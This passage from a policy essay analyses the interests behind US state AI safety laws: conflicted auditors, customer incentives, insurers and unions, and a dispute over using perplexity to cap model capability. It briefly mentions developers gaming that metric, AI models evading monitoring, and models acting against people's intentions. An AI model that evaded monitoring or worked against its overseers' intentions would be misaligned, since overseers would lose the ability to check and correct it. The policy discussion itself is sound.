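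Small developers have said little themselves, and investors have mostly spoken for them. A venture fund has its own reasons to object, because it owns parts of many companies that hope to grow past the threshold, and sometimes part of OpenAI. Open-model developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, can't withdraw a model or watch how people use it, so they might be unable to meet a duty to monitor misuse. That objection could be sound, but legislators should check it, as NHTSA checked Glickenhaus's claim about manual cars.

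A more realistic form of capture is a weak rule that makes a company look safer than it is. Illinois checks a developer's conduct against the developer's own framework, so a developer can make the audit easier by promising less. The NYU centre quotes one commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that a company had broken it. California's furniture test had a similar weakness.

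Auditors may also lack independence, because developers hire them. If ten developers exceed the threshold and five firms audit two each, a firm that loses a client by reporting a failure loses half its audit income. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and screens them for conflicts of interest, but being paid by the developer is itself a conflict.

There is good evidence that auditors may misreport when the firms they audit choose and pay them, and that this can be fixed. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a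 central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

A state could do the same with AI audits by charging developers a levy and choosing the auditor itself. Auditors would still be paid, so they would have little reason to object unless they expected to win more clients by being lenient. No auditing firm appears to have lobbied publicly for SB 315, and with so few clients, audit income may be too small to pay for much lobbying.

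### Customers who pay for failures

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a direct reason to want it to fail less. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss. Decisions happen in this order:

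1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the developer.
3. Each agency adds safety training of its own, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Suppose an agency would lose $400,000 a year to failures if it trained on 1,000 examples, and that doubling the number of examples halves the loss. If each 1,000 examples cost $4,000, the agency does best with 10,000 examples. It then spends $40,000 on training and loses $40,000 to failures, and any more training would cost more than it saved.

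If the developer improves its model by the equivalent of 6,000 of those examples, the agency buys only 4,000 more and saves $24,000. The agency's chatbot is no safer than before, but the developer can ask for a higher fee to get part of the saving. If they split it evenly, the developer earns an extra $12,000 from each agency. A developer can therefore profit from preventing accidents even if it pays nothing when they happen.

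The developer may still invest too little. The improvement saves 50 agencies $1.2m in total, of which the developer collects $600,000. If the improvement costs $900,000, the developer won't make it, although the agencies would be better off paying for it together. They don't pool their money because each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer, financed partly by taxing the industry, could solve this.

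Competition between the agencies usually pushes the other way. An agency whose chatbot fails less has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so each trains more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, five firms with moderately similar products would each do about 53% more safety training than that. But adding competitors can also reduce training, because each firm has less business to protect. Each of the five would do about 17% less training than each firm in a market of two.

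In this model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment in safety, though a very strict standard can drive the developer out of the market or lead customers not to use AI. Fines for failures also raise investment, because they make each accident more expensive for the firm that has it.

These results come from a mathematical model, not data, and they depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the competing firms are identical, there is only one developer, regulators enforce rules perfectly, and AI gives no firm enough advantage to ruin its rivals. Most importantly, it covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophic risk, which the state laws address. An agency has a reason to pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but no similar reason to pay for protection against an AI model that helps somebody build a weapon, because it would bear almost none of that loss.

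Business customers will probably press developers about ordinary failures, mostly through contracts, and stay out of debates over catastrophe laws. Once a law makes these customers pay for harms, they may ask developers to share the cost, as Revolut asked Meta to do with scam refunds, but there is little sign of this yet.

### Insurers, security firms, lawyers and unions

Insurers are wary enough of AI's risks to exclude them from many policies, but they have taken no prominent public position on the three state laws. Incident reports and audits would give them the claims data they lack, and a legal requirement to insure could give them a new market. They would probably resist a rule that made them cover catastrophes at a price they couldn't calculate. Car insurers campaigned for air bags when claims were rising faster than customers could afford, so insurers would be most likely to campaign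 for AI safety standards after several large payouts.

Security firms have little at stake in the laws as written. A stronger law might require developers to protect their models from theft, as Anthropic proposes, and security firms would sell that protection. They would also have an interest in any licence required to use the strongest models. There is no evidence yet that they have asked for either.

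Injury lawyers gain nothing directly from SB 315, because nobody can sue under it, but a national law could take away claims they bring now. Leading the Future's single rulebook would override state laws, and if it also overrode ordinary injury claims, the American Association for Justice would almost certainly fight it. The negotiations of 2018 suggest that a national AI law that left those claims alone might face much less resistance. The association helped to decide Democrats' votes in those negotiations, and Democrats will control both houses from January.

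Two teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, helped fund Guardrails Alliance, which also takes donations from people who work in AI, according to Gage. The group opposed five candidates in the general election and all five lost, though most were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. It says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and its main concern is who controls the technology.

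A union that worries about its members' jobs may care little about catastrophe audits, because even a perfectly safe model could replace a teacher. But such a union can be a valuable ally. The truck framework, which included protections for drivers, passed its committee far more easily than the car bill did. A similar AI bill would combine audits with limits on replacing workers, though AI developers that support the audits might well oppose the limits.

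### The dispute over the yardstick

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal on 30 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

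Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback, comes later.

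Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December but objected to relying on that measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out Kaplan's objections:

- The measure misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model, but o3 scores 149 for overall capability against 137 for GPT-4.5. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.
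- Developers could game it by changing their training so that the number looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is likelier to produce models that act against people's intentions.

Kaplan's first objection is sound no matter who makes it. The figures concern OpenAI's own models, and Pachocki had conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). Lorica, an outside commentator, similarly compares o3 with the older GPT-4o, which had roughly the same pretraining result and scored 127, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

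The motives on both sides are harder to judge. Outsiders can't tell which company a perplexity limit would stop first, because the companies measure perplexity on different text. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, so it could have profited from a limit that ignored them, and it had little reason to point out that loophole if it wanted to use it. But an argument about measurement can also delay having any limit, as the carmakers' argument about repeated braking tests might have done.

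As an alternative, Kaplan proposed that developers also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The carmakers' example suggests we should check this proposal. These measures are closer to the danger than perplexity is, but they are harder to define, and the developers would do the measuring. OpenAI's plan has no role for government either, whereas Amodei had called for legislation a few hours before Altman and Brockman published it.

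The state laws depend on a threshold that may be out of date. California counts a model as "frontier" only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains covered, but a rival that became efficient enough to stay below it would not be, however capable its models were.

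Developers who agree on the need for limits will very likely keep arguing about how to measure them, as carmakers did over braking tests and saw makers did over the probe. A developer could settle some of this on its own by putting a numerical limit in its published framework, which would give Illinois's auditors something definite to check from 2028.
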